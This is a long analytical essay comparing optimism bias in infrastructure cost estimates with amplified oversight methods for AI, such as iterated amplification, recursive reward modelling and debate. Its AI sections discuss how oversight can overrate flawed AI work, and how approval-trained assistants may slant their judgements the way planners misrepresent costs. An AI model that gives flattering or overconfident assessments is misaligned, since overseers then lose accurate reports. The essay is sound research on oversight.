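# Systematic optimism in decomposed estimates and what it means for amplified oversight of AI

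## The argument and the two practices it compares

A decomposed estimate is a judgement about something large, made by judging its parts separately and combining the results. Engineers estimate the cost of railways and dams this way, and their totals have often been too low. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have proposed supervising advanced AI systems in a similar way, by splitting a question that is too hard for one person into easier ones, answering those, and combining the answers. They call these methods amplified oversight, or scalable oversight. If adding up parts has made engineers too optimistic, it might do the same to people who supervise AI.

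Suppose a city wants to build a tram line. An estimator lists the work: twelve kilometres of track to lay, eighteen stations to build, and several hundred pipes and cables to move. She uses records from earlier projects to find the unit price of each item, multiplies by the quantities, and adds up the costs to give the council a total.

Suppose an AI system has written a two-hundred-page research report, and nobody at the laboratory has time to check all of it. The person in charge divides the work among AI assistants. One goes through the data, another reruns the code, and others check the citations and whether the conclusions follow from the results. She then combines their findings and accepts or rejects the report without judging the whole directly, as the tram estimator did with the parts of that estimate.

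### Three proposals from 2018

Developers already train AI models partly by having people rate the models' answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This method becomes unreliable once raters can no longer tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Sometimes the work is too difficult for them to judge, but the online essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* treats lack of time as the more central case, in which a person could eventually understand any single action of the AI but does not have time to study every action for that long.

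The easiest way to understand the proposal called iterated amplification is through a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought. You have fifteen minutes for a task, but you can give up to 100 subtasks to copies of yourself who work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. In the next step, each copy gets 100 copies of its own.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a training method on this pattern. A person receives a hard question and thinks of a helpful subquestion, which a copy of the AI model answers. After several rounds, the person weighs the replies and writes a final answer. The model trains on the result so that it learns to produce such answers in one step. The improved model then serves as the assistant for slightly harder questions. Christiano and colleagues tried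 this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program standing in for the human. The model learned them almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers. They acknowledged that this did not show whether people can split up messy real-world questions.

Recursive reward modelling divides the evaluation of a task but leaves the task itself whole. A reward model is a program that learns from a user's feedback to score outcomes as the user would. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a chain of AI agents, each trained on a simpler task than the next one, which it helps the user evaluate. One of its examples is close to the research report above. One agent runs experiments and writes a paper, and another reviews whether the experiments were run correctly and reported accurately.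 The user splits the evaluation into parts and combines the results. Leike and colleagues insisted that the parts cover everything, because training may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. Estimators face a similar problem, since a station missing from the list adds nothing to the total. The paper left open whether the assistants' small mistakes grow into larger ones further along the chain.

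*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Asked where to go on holiday, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The argument narrows until it reaches a point that the judge can settle, without either system listing every consideration for and against Bali.

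This makes debate an awkward comparison for cost estimates. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes task decomposition as a breadth-first search through all the sub-problems and debate as a depth-first search down a single line of argument. A debate judge doesn't add up estimates, so optimism would have to come from the judge or from a flaw in a long argument that neither debater finds. Irving and colleagues did worry that judges might show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits what one already believes.

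Google DeepMind calls the whole family "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the company's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, defines the ideal as human feedback on an AI's output that is as good as the person could give if they understood all the reasons behind the output and had unlimited ability to reflect. In one of the paper's examples, expert lawyers would take a very long time to verify a legal contract of several thousand pages, but a second AI could point to a few suspect lines that a person could quickly judge. In general, the overseer reduces a question that is too hard to supervise to questions that Shah and colleagues hypothesise people can supervise. They caution that "humans may be systematically biased even for fairly simple questions", and suggest modelling the bias and correcting for it if it proves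 a problem in practice.

Researchers don't yet know how much of this works. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. It also reports that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge does not, but does little otherwise. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that scalable oversight is part of the leading laboratories' plans, but that no method now in use definitely works at scale.

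### Errors that cancel and errors that pile up

Every estimate contains errors, but most of them are little cause for concern. Suppose a project has 100 parts, each of which will really cost £1 million. The estimates for the parts scatter around the true cost, typically missing by £200,000 in either direction, and the errors are independent. Most of the errors cancel when the estimates are added, so the typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of parts. Here it is £200,000 × √100, or £2 million, which is 2 per cent of the true £100 million.

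If the same estimator also prices every part 10 per cent low on average, the total comes to about £90 million. Splitting the project into a thousand finer parts would further reduce the scatter, which is noise, but the total would still be about £10 million short. That shortfall is due to systematic optimism, which is error that falls on average on the favourable side. For a tram line, this means a cost estimate that is too low, and for an AI's work, a rating of quality or safety that is too high.

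Misses that average out to zero can still share a cause, as when one wrong forecast of steel prices affects every part of the estimate. If all 100 misses moved together, the total would typically be out by £20 million instead of £2 million. Correlated error differs from optimism because it makes the total too high as often as too low, but it can do as much damage on a single project.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg is the best-known advocate of the view that the problem with infrastructure estimates is systematic optimism. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, states bluntly, "The problem with cost overrun is not error but bias". His *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) adds that planners underestimate costs and overestimate benefits at the same time, so the two mistakes reinforce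 each other, whereas random errors could have offset each other.

Evidence that AI judges make systematic errors does not by itself show that they are optimistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of panels of AI models that grade other models' output, cites earlier work in which the graders' errors depended systematically on such things as the position of an answer or the wording of the prompt. A grader that prefers whichever answer comes first is biased, but it does not favour bad work in particular.

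### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for expecting optimism in amplified oversight has four premises.

1. Estimates of infrastructure costs that people assemble from parts run optimistic.
2. The cause lies in estimating by parts, or in the judgement that people use to do it.
3. Recursive oversight, in which people or AI assistants judge the pieces of a question and pass their answers up, shares that cause.
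4. The corrections that help project estimates are missing or weaker for oversight.

Therefore amplified oversight will overrate AI work.

How far oversight inherits the problem depends on which of the two causes in the premise is responsible. If splitting a thing up causes the problem, every method that splits inherits it, whoever or whatever judges the pieces. If the planners' judgement is at fault, oversight inherits the problem only to the extent that its judges make the same mistakes. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) supports the second explanation. It argues that the main problem is that planners underestimate complexity and changes of scope, rather than those things themselves. It attributes this to overconfidence and to strategic misrepresentation, which means putting forward deliberately favourable figures to win approval. An AI assistant checking citations has no project to get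 approved, but it may have had plenty of training in pleasing people, which could have a similar effect.

The idea behind the best-known correction goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the project, such as its track, its stations and a gas main in the way, while one who takes the outside view looks at how similar projects turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the outside view as placing a project in the statistical distribution of past outcomes, without trying to forecast the particular events that will affect it.

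The tram estimator's method falls between the two practices. She takes her unit prices from past projects, but she has not asked how far off earlier totals were. Similarly, a laboratory overseeing AI might know that its assistants catch nearly all bad citations and broken code without knowing how often a report that passed every check turned out to be wrong.

The analogy pairs the terms of the two practices as follows.

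| Costing a project | Overseeing AI work |
|---|---|
| Unit price of track or a station | Leaf judgement: a verdict on a smallest sub-question |
| Addition | Aggregation rule: whatever combines the leaf judgements |
| Total | Verdict on the whole piece of work |
| Cost overrun | Flaw that the verdict missed |

The bottom row obscures a large difference in how errors come to light. The city eventually builds the tram line and pays for it, so it discovers if the estimate was too low. When an overseer passes flawed work (a false acceptance), no comparable event reveals the mistake, and the flaw may surface years later or never. This makes optimism in oversight harder to demonstrate, and it also removes the record of past misses that an outside view needs.

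Costs add, so any amount missing from a part is also missing from the total. Verdicts combine in other ways, such as by a vote or by a rule that accepts the work only if every part passes. Under that rule, one strict assistant can cause the work to be rejected even if ten others are lenient. A bias in the judgements of individual parts may therefore be smaller in the final verdict.

### Who has made the comparison

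No published work appears to make or test this comparison as a whole, but parts of it can be found in several places, including the founding paper on iterated amplification. In that paper, Christiano and colleagues used the comparison of two public transit designs as an example of a decomposable question. They broke it down into usefulness, cost and risks, then broke those down further. Under construction costs they listed two steps: find comparable projects and estimate their costs, then work out how this project differs. Part of the breakdown therefore already used an outside view, but they did not discuss whether estimates of this kind tend to be too low.

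The closest published argument is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, which does not mention cost overruns. It considers a plan to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next generation of AI is safe. The paper argues that the resulting safety assessments could be badly overconfident even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. The evidence is also correlated. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe look overwhelming together, but they are much weaker evidence if they all rest on the same assumption. And an over-optimistic assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the mistake, so the field cannot count on learning from its failures. This supports the premise about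 missing corrections fairly directly. It gives less support to the premise that oversight shares the cause of cost overruns, because Bowkis and colleagues do not blame decomposition itself, which they consider useful as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

AI models show something like the planner's error when they forecast their own work. *BAGEN* (2026) had AI agents predict, at successive points in a task, how much of their computing budget they would still use. Across 20 pairings of model and task, underestimates outnumbered overestimates at every stage. But these agents were forecasting their own work, like the tram's promoter, whereas an overseer judges somebody else's.

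*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a test on overseers, an experiment with 416 human raters. In one arm, an AI split each question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident of and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy, taking the most common answer among three raters, was 64.5 per cent with this help and 62.5 per cent without it. On the questions that the AI got wrong when working alone, however, accuracy was 21.8 per cent with help and 36.2 per cent without. When raters judged detailed plans for AI agents, those with help recognised fewer of the unsafe plans (84.9 per cent, against 89.7 per cent without help) but more of the safe ones, as would be expected if the help shifted them towards favourable verdicts.

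This result is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems. Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so something other than the assistance may explain the differences. On one of their datasets, the AI had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, which left raters mostly reviewing its answers. In another arm, which did no splitting, the AI offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, and recognition of unsafe plans was lower still, at 81.2 per cent. The two arms used different AI models, so comparing them proves little, but deference to the AI's suggestions would explain the gap at least as well as any harm from judging in parts.

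## How often infrastructure estimates fall short, and the dispute over why

How often infrastructure estimates fall short can depend on which estimate is compared with the final cost, because planners estimate a project's cost several times before it opens and rarely give the same figure twice.

Suppose the council first enters its tram line in a transport plan at £200 million. After two years of surveys and design, it votes to build the line at an estimated £280 million. A contractor signs for £300 million, and the finished line costs £310 million. The overrun is 55 per cent against the first plan, 11 per cent against the estimate at the decision to build, and 3 per cent against the contract. All three figures are correct, and much of the academic dispute about overruns comes from people measuring them against different estimates.

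### Where to start counting

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, define an overrun as the amount by which actual cost exceeds estimated cost, usually as a percentage of the estimate. Both figures must be at constant prices, so that ordinary inflation doesn't count as an overrun. They measure overruns from the budget at the decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved the project had accurate information. Someone checking how well contractors keep to their bids would measure from the contract price instead.

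The moment of decision can be hard to identify. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the date of formal approval by a parliament, a public authority or a company board. They acknowledge that the real decision often came much earlier, when the project passed a point of no return, and that overruns measured from that point would typically be substantially larger.

Even in constant prices, the size of a measured overrun depends on which price index is used. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, reports that Swedish construction costs rose by 14 per cent between the national plans of 2010 and 2014, while general inflation was 5 per cent. He adjusted his estimates with the construction index, which removes the full 14 per cent. Adjusting only for general inflation would have produced larger overruns.

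### What the records show

The best-known figures come from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects built in 20 countries between 1910 and 1998. It found that 86 per cent of the projects cost more than estimated, and that the average overrun was 28 per cent. *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (2007), Flyvbjerg's inaugural lecture at Delft, gave the average overrun by type: 44.7 per cent for 58 rail projects, 33.8 per cent for 33 bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 per cent for 167 roads. Estimates had not improved over the 70 years the study covered.

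Overruns varied widely between projects. For bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation (how far a single project typically falls from the average) was 62.4 percentage points, nearly twice the average overrun. Flyvbjerg's group later enlarged the sample to 806 projects and then to 2,062, and reported in 2018 that the original results held up in the larger samples.

Jonas Eliasson's Swedish figures are very different. He works at Linköping University and the Swedish Transport Administration, so he was studying his own agency's estimates. Sweden revises its twelve-year national investment plan every four years. A project normally enters the plan in early planning, moves to late planning, and then becomes ready for construction, and the government has to approve each move. Eliasson followed the projects that entered the plan from 2010 onwards. Their estimated cost rose by almost 60 per cent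 on average between first appearing in the plan and being ready for construction. A minority of projects accounted for most of that increase, since half rose by 20 per cent or less.

Costs changed little after the final go-ahead. In Eliasson's second, partly overlapping set of 276 projects, which finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs averaged 4 per cent above the estimate at the go-ahead, and the median overrun was 1 per cent.

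Paul Chapman, from the Oxford business school where Flyvbjerg held a chair, sought complete public records, partly because other researchers can't inspect most of Flyvbjerg's data. In *Project delivery performance* (2024), he examined all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. Among the 134 with cost figures, the median overrun was 2.4 per cent, and 42 per cent came in on or under budget. In *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance*, he found a median overrun of 2.7 per cent on 201 Swedish road projects and a median underrun of 1.8 per cent on 67 Swedish rail projects. The Swedish study doesn't add much to Eliasson's, because both use the same agency's projects over many of the same years.

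| Projects | Estimate compared with final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 258 transport projects in 20 countries (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) | Formal decision to build | Mean 28% |
| 134 English road schemes (Chapman) | Final decision to build | Mean 10.4%, median 2.4% |
| 276 Swedish road and rail projects (Eliasson) | Final go-ahead | Mean 4%, median 1% |
| 201 Swedish road projects (Chapman) | Construction decision | Median 2.7% |
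| 67 Swedish rail projects (Chapman) | Construction decision | Median −1.8% |

Some of the gap between Oxford's two camps arises because Chapman's headline figures are medians and Flyvbjerg's is a mean, and a few disastrous projects can raise a mean without changing the median. When mean overruns on roads are compared, the figures are 10.4 per cent for the English roads and 20.4 per cent for Flyvbjerg's. That difference is still large, but much smaller than 2.4 against 28. Ten of the eleven English schemes with forecasts of £150 million or more came in below forecast, and the programme as a whole cost less than planned.

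The English record also improved, from a median overrun of 11 per cent for schemes completed in 2001–2008 to a median underrun of 6 per cent for those completed in 2009–2016. Chapman credits changes in policy and practice, such as better cost estimation and stricter appraisal. But Forster (2018) notes in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* that the British government had by then accepted Flyvbjerg's diagnosis and introduced adjustments for optimism bias. If some of the later forecasts already included such an adjustment, one would expect a small underrun even from planners whose initial estimates were still too low.

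Whether the right number for Sweden is 60 per cent or 4 depends on when the government commits itself to a project. Formally, it decides at the final go-ahead, when the design is settled and the estimate is good. In practice, Eliasson argues, it decides when it puts a project in the plan, because projects hardly ever leave the plan, and each revision usually drops fewer than a handful and often none. If so, the early estimate is the relevant one under the test Flyvbjerg's group proposed, which is whether decision makers had accurate information when they committed themselves, and that estimate was far too low.

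Norway has examples of the same pattern. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills, 2026) describes earlier work on twelve Norwegian projects where estimates grew by about 350 per cent on average before construction and by about 45 per cent during it. The researchers picked those projects for their exceptionally high overruns, so the figures indicate when costs grow, not how much they usually grow. Italy may be an exception. Eliasson cites a study there that found large overruns during construction, after authorities had, if anything, overestimated what they would need.

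The premise that infrastructure estimates are optimistic is therefore well supported for early estimates. Whether late estimates are optimistic depends on who makes them, and two competent national agencies have nearly eliminated the problem.

### Optimism

Flyvbjerg's group has long offered two explanations, which *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) calls delusion and deception. Delusion is optimism bias, the tendency to expect one's own plans to go better than similar plans have gone. A planner who takes the inside view pictures each step of her project working and gives too little weight to what could go wrong.

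Psychologists have found this tendency in many settings. In one study that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted, although the researchers had asked for realistic predictions. A related weakness is anchoring, in which people start from the first number they see and adjust too little. Planners start from the number in the project's plan. They add a contingency for surprises, but they already judge what is normal by the plan, so the contingency is too small.

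The best industrial evidence in their paper comes from a RAND Corporation study of 44 chemical plants that used new processes, with owners including 3M, du Pont and Texaco. Construction cost more than twice the initial estimate, and managers kept underestimating at every later stage. These were private companies spending their own money, so nobody needed to mislead a government, although a manager might still have needed to persuade a board.

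However, road planners underestimated costs without generally overestimating traffic, whereas one would expect optimists by temperament to do both. Flyvbjerg found that traffic on 183 roads averaged 9.5 per cent above forecast, with about as many underestimates as overestimates. Rail planners did overestimate demand, with passenger numbers averaging 51.4 per cent below forecast across 25 projects.

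The evidence on benefits is also mixed in the countries where costs came in close to budget. Chapman reports that planners of 82 Swedish roads had forecast a typical net return of 0.6 kronor per krona invested, but a reassessment five years after opening put it at 1.6, so the forecasts were much too pessimistic. In England they were too optimistic. Two-thirds of the schemes had a lower ratio of benefits to costs than forecast, and the median fell from 4.3 to 2.9. Chapman nevertheless rules out biased planning as an explanation for the English results. That may be fair for the costs, but his figures on benefits are evidence against it.

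### Deception

Planners may also know the real cost and report a lower one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote in 2002 that underestimation is "best explained by strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying".

A local government competing with others for national money has a motive to underestimate what its tunnel will cost. It knows more about the tunnel than the ministry does, and the next election will usually come before the final bill. Flyvbjerg and colleagues treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has interests of its own. A big project has several layers of this problem, since taxpayers rely on a national or state government, which relies on a local one, which relies on its analysts and contractors.

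In interviews in the 1980s, many forecasters told Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, that they had had to revise their figures until their superiors were satisfied. One planner admitted repeatedly raising passenger forecasts and lowering cost estimates for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project opened with fewer passengers and higher costs than forecast, the politician told the press that the staff seemed to have made a big mistake. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi heard similar accounts from planners in Britain in 2004. One told them, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high costs reduce the chances of national funding. Another described project approval as "passing the test", after which "you are in".

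The Sydney Opera House is the standard example of an extreme cost overrun. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, publicised a budget of 7 million Australian dollars, but the building cost 102 million. Cahill rushed to start construction before an election and, according to a later premier, told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop it.

Interviews like these show that some planners falsify estimates, but not how many do, or how much of the average overrun of 28 per cent is due to them. Flyvbjerg suggested that honest optimism explains most of the overrun where political pressure is low, and deception explains most of it where pressure is high. This is plausible, but he offered it as a sketch and did not measure pressure on actual projects.

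Sweden is an awkward case for the theory. The Transport Administration both plans and builds the projects, and its budget depends on the total national grant rather than on any single estimate, so Eliasson sees little reason for it to lowball. He accepts that outside promoters have a strong incentive to do so. The government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has properly assessed it, which gives those promoters a chance to push low estimates.

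### A project that changes

Sometimes the city builds something other than what the estimator priced. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, hold that this is the usual cause of overruns. In their 2018 paper, which Forster quotes at length, they attribute overruns to "changes in scope and definition" between a project's inception and its completion. They call people who share this view evolutionists and Flyvbjerg's camp psycho-strategists.

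Andalib and Mills give two examples of projects whose scope changed. In Norway, planners set out to upgrade an old ski jump and finished with two new hills and a large arena for the 2007 Skiing World Cup. In Stuttgart, 16 years passed between the approval of a railway project and the start of construction, and the scope changed greatly in the meantime. The Norwegian estimate may have been accurate for the upgrade originally planned. Comparing it with the cost of an arena shows that the plan changed, but shows little about the estimator's arithmetic.

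Other cases are harder to classify. The early estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out the redesign of the surrounding roads, which went ahead as a separate project and cost more than the opera house. One could call that a change of scope, an oversight or a trick, and nobody could tell which from the final accounts alone. The Norwegian researchers who studied the case thought that some of the low estimates in their sample were politically or strategically motivated.

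### Decisions that nobody reopens

Eliasson focuses more on why governments act on early estimates than on why those estimates are wrong. Early on, nobody knows the soil conditions or the final design, so no method can estimate the cost accurately. These errors would do little harm if governments treated their first decision as provisional, but they almost never drop projects that turn out too expensive, a problem that he and others call lock-in.

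Lock-in pushes costs up in several ways. Once people are sure a project will go ahead, its manager's job is to get it done, and finding a cheaper design brings little reward. Each proposed addition has visible supporters, and no one speaks up for the project elsewhere that the money could have paid for. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation is essential can hold out for extras, because everyone knows that cancellation isn't a real threat. Promoters also have more reason to understate the cost at the start, since approval depends on the early estimate.

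Choosing projects on uncertain estimates also favours those whose costs happen to be underestimated. Eliasson thinks this statistical effect alone could produce overruns, even if nobody was biased.

His account fits the timing better than a general habit of underpricing does, since that habit should make late estimates too low as well, and in Sweden they are nearly right on average. It also helps explain why the effects of the other causes last. Optimism, deception and changes of scope all do more damage when nobody goes back to check. Eliasson says it may be impossible to work out how much each contributes, but he doesn't think this matters much, because the remedy is always to reassess the project when the estimate rises and be willing to cancel it. The relative contributions do matter for amplified oversight, because the judges might share the planner's optimism without having the same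 political motives.

### The 2018 exchange

The dispute was hostile in tone. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui titled their paper *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, and Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors replied that calling their main finding a canard was an insult to ducks. The exchange also contained several real arguments, and neither side won all of them.

The critics were wrong that 258 projects were too few to represent the many thousands built in the period. They calculated that the study needed 383, but the sample size a survey needs hardly depends on the size of a large population. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out, a poll of Iceland needs as many respondents as a poll of the United States. The better complaint was that the sample was unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg's team had included every project whose data it considered reliable, and had admitted in 2002 that such projects were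 probably not typical. It argued that overruns were actually worse than the sample showed, because managers who keep good records probably manage well in other ways, and those with embarrassing overruns have reason to hide them. That is a reasonable guess about the direction of the error, but significance tests cannot confirm it, because they account for chance in random sampling and this sample wasn't random.

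Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also said that the estimates weren't comparable. No international standard sets how detailed an estimate must be when a government decides to build, so one country may decide from a sketch and another from full drawings. Flyvbjerg's group agreed that there was no such standard, but replied that it compared percentage overruns, not costs. This doesn't really answer the objection, because estimates from sketches will miss by larger percentages than estimates from drawings, as Eliasson's figures later more or less showed.

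The critics' evidence on the frequency of overruns was weak. They cited a study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, in which only 34 per cent of projects went over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the institute had assumed no early overrun for the 68 per cent of projects without data on early costs, and had removed 56 of the projects with the largest overruns from a database of 542. In a smaller set of 51 projects that its researchers compiled by hand, 65 per cent overran, by an average of 52 per cent. Love himself had earlier published a study of 58 Australian projects in which 95 per cent overran, even though he measured from the contract, which normally gives lower figures.

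The critics also argued that "error or lie" is a false choice, because it leaves out every ordinary reason for a project to cost more, and that nobody had shown any evidence of lying. In reply, the group cited interviews by Wachs and others, which do count as evidence, and said that delusion and deception can occur together in the same project. But the group's claim had also become broader. The 2002 paper had presented lying as the best explanation, while by 2018 the group attributed overruns to "human bias, psychological and political", which covers many more cases.

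Flyvbjerg and colleagues call bias the "root cause" of overruns because they see it as the start of a causal chain. In their account, biased planners underestimate how much a project will grow, the growth then comes as a surprise, and the surprise produces the overrun. Scope changes, difficult ground and bad weather come later in the chain.

This is partly right. An agency that has built forty tram lines can't foresee a particular burial ground under a particular stop, but it can foresee that something will turn up, and its estimates are at fault if they never allow for that. Faulty estimates don't show that the planners were biased, though. An agency might require estimators to price only the current design, and require whoever adds to the design later to ask for more money. Its estimates would nearly always be too low, although nobody involved was deluded or lying. Almost any surprise can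 be redescribed as a failure to expect it, so calling that failure the root cause does not by itself explain why it happened.

The same gap appears in the group's main statistical argument, which is that honest errors would be overestimates about as often as underestimates. The actual errors fall mostly in one direction, and the 2002 team found that a result this lopsided had less than a one in a thousand chance of occurring if both directions were equally likely. Flyvbjerg and colleagues base their slogan "not error but bias" on this result.

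The word "bias" has two meanings here. In statistics, it means error that leans in one direction on average. The test does show that kind of bias, and Flyvbjerg's critics would have to accept it as systematic optimism in the projects studied. But a test on totals can't show bias in the psychological sense, which is a distortion in someone's thinking. Eliasson rejects outright the inference from the first kind to the second, because selection could tilt the errors even if the estimate for every candidate project was fair. A rule to price only the current design would also tilt them.

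Flyvbjerg and his colleagues also argued that if poor technique were to blame, estimates should have improved as techniques did, but they hadn't improved in 70 years. Chapman replies that English road estimates did improve, so by the same reasoning technique and management must have mattered there. However, one agency's improvement over 16 years doesn't explain why so many others failed to improve over 70 years.

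### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still disagreed about the causes in 2026. Andalib and Mills started with 1,302 papers on cost overruns from 2015 to 2025 and read 108 of them closely. They conclude that optimism bias and misrepresentation, so far as they apply, matter mainly in the early phase of a project, before the scope is settled, and much less during construction. This would resolve much of the dispute, since Flyvbjerg's explanations would hold for the estimates that get projects started and the evolutionists would be right about much of what happens afterwards.

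This reading is sensible, but it isn't proven. Of the 108 papers, 66 relied on the opinions of people in the industry, typically by having them rate a list of possible causes. Only 15 looked at how the causes affect one another, and only one of those worked out the links from data. Project managers who rank "scope change" above "optimism" on a questionnaire are also unlikely to report their own optimism.

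Andalib and Mills consider Sweden's system of staged approvals a success because estimates at the last stage come close to final costs. But in his own 2024 account, Eliasson thought that the stages produced good estimates and that the government went ahead regardless of them.

### Totals without their parts

The records behind this dispute can't show whether estimating by parts causes the underestimates. They contain estimated and actual totals for each project, sometimes with a few estimates in between. To isolate the effect of splitting, one group of estimators would have to price projects in parts while a similar group priced the same projects whole, at the same stage, to see which came closer to the actual totals. Flyvbjerg, Eliasson and Chapman compared estimates with outcomes, but didn't compare these two methods.

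A little evidence suggests that splitting projects into parts is not the cause of the low estimates. Swedish estimates were worst at the beginning, when estimators had only a vague project to divide up, and best at the end, when they could list the work in detail. If adding up parts made totals too low, one might expect the most finely divided estimates to be the lowest. But late estimates also benefit from soil surveys and a finished design, so better information could be hiding some harm from splitting.

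A second hint comes from Norway, where projects have recently come in slightly under budget. Andalib and Mills describe a method used there that divides a project into 8 to 12 large cost categories and gives each a low, a likely and a high figure. Estimators then break down whichever category contributes most to the uncertainty, and repeat this until they have 30 or 40 items. Outside reviewers also check the estimates before the budget is approved, so the results can't be credited to the method alone, but estimating by parts evidently doesn't always produce a total that is too low.

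The records also don't show which parts of the estimates went wrong. Eliasson found that Swedish planning documents at best note what planners added to a project or removed from it, and rarely what the change cost. The overruns could have come from items that estimators priced too low, items they forgot, or items that someone added later. In AI oversight, a price that is too low corresponds to a lenient judgement on one sub-question, and a forgotten item to a sub-question that nobody asked. Later additions have no obvious counterpart when an overseer is judging a finished piece of work, so if they account for most of the overrun, much of the infrastructure record has little bearing on AI oversight.

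## Why sound estimates of parts can add up to too low a total

An estimator can price every part of a tram line honestly, using the actual costs of past work, and still arrive at a total that is too low. This can happen even if she isn't hopeful about the project or under pressure from anyone. Costs have long upper tails, lists of parts leave things out, and the parts have to fit together. Each of these can put the estimated total below what the line will cost on average. Correlation between the costs of the parts doesn't change that average, but it makes a large miss much more likely.

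### Typical costs and average costs

Moving a gas main usually costs about what the last one cost. Sometimes it costs a little less, and occasionally the main runs through the foundations of a theatre and the job costs three times as much. Costs can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so most jobs cost close to a typical figure and a few cost far more. In this skewed distribution, the few expensive jobs raise the average cost (the mean) above the most likely cost (the mode).

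The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, is a standard description of this shape. Suppose the tram line has ten parts, each with a lognormal cost whose most likely value is £10 million and whose log standard deviation, σ, is 0.5. About two-thirds of such parts cost between £7.8 million and £21.2 million. The mean of a lognormal is its mode multiplied by e^(1.5σ²), so each part costs 10 × e^0.375, or about £14.55 million, on average. If the estimator adds up the most likely cost of each part, her total is £100 million, but the average total cost is about £145.5 million.

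Each part has a 31 per cent chance of costing £10 million or less. But the whole line costs £100 million or less only if savings on some parts make up for overruns on others, and the savings are usually too small for that. If the parts' costs vary independently, the chance of this is less than 2 per cent.

Using real records doesn't prevent this. The estimator might use the most common price, or leave out the theatre job because it was so unusual. The *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, lists ignoring outliers among the reasons programmes end up with overly optimistic estimates.

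Splitting the line into parts doesn't cause the shortfall by itself. The means of the parts add up to the mean of the whole, so she would have reached £145.5 million from the same records if she had used the mean price of each part. She would have overshot if she had priced every part at a figure with an 80 per cent chance of being enough, because her total would have been about £196 million, when about £165 million gives the whole line the same chance.

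GAO works through a more realistic case, a programme to buy 32 drones, each divided into seven parts. The parts' most likely costs add up to $77 million per drone, or $2.47 billion in all. Analysts give each part a minimum and a maximum cost. A computer then draws a random cost for each part from its range, adds up the costs, and repeats this thousands of times. The median total is $2.61 billion, and only about 15 per cent of the totals are $2.47 billion or less.

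Nearly all of the gap comes from the software. Its most likely cost is $35.5 million per drone, with a minimum of $32.3 million and a maximum of $52.5 million. In the triangular distribution that analysts typically use, the average cost is the mean of those three figures, $40.1 million, which is $4.6 million more than the most likely cost. The average costs of the other six parts add up to only $0.6 million more than the sum of their most likely costs.

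Cost estimators have long known about this. Book (2004), in *How To Make Your Cost Estimate*, gave it as the theoretical reason for analysing cost risk, and NASA (2015) warns in its handbook for estimators that adding up most likely costs understates the total in most cases. The usual remedy is a simulation like the one for the drones, but it works only if the ranges are wide enough. According to GAO, experts capture at best 70 per cent of the possible range. One correction is to assume that 15 per cent of outcomes fall below the expert's minimum and 15 per cent above the maximum.

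The shortfall also shrinks quickly as the estimator learns more about the project. The mean is about 45 per cent above the mode when σ is 0.5, 6 per cent above when σ is 0.2, and 1.5 per cent above when σ is 0.1. An agency that always used most likely costs would therefore produce estimates that were far too low at the start of a project and nearly right at the end, with no change in its method or attitude.

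### The shape of the Swedish overruns

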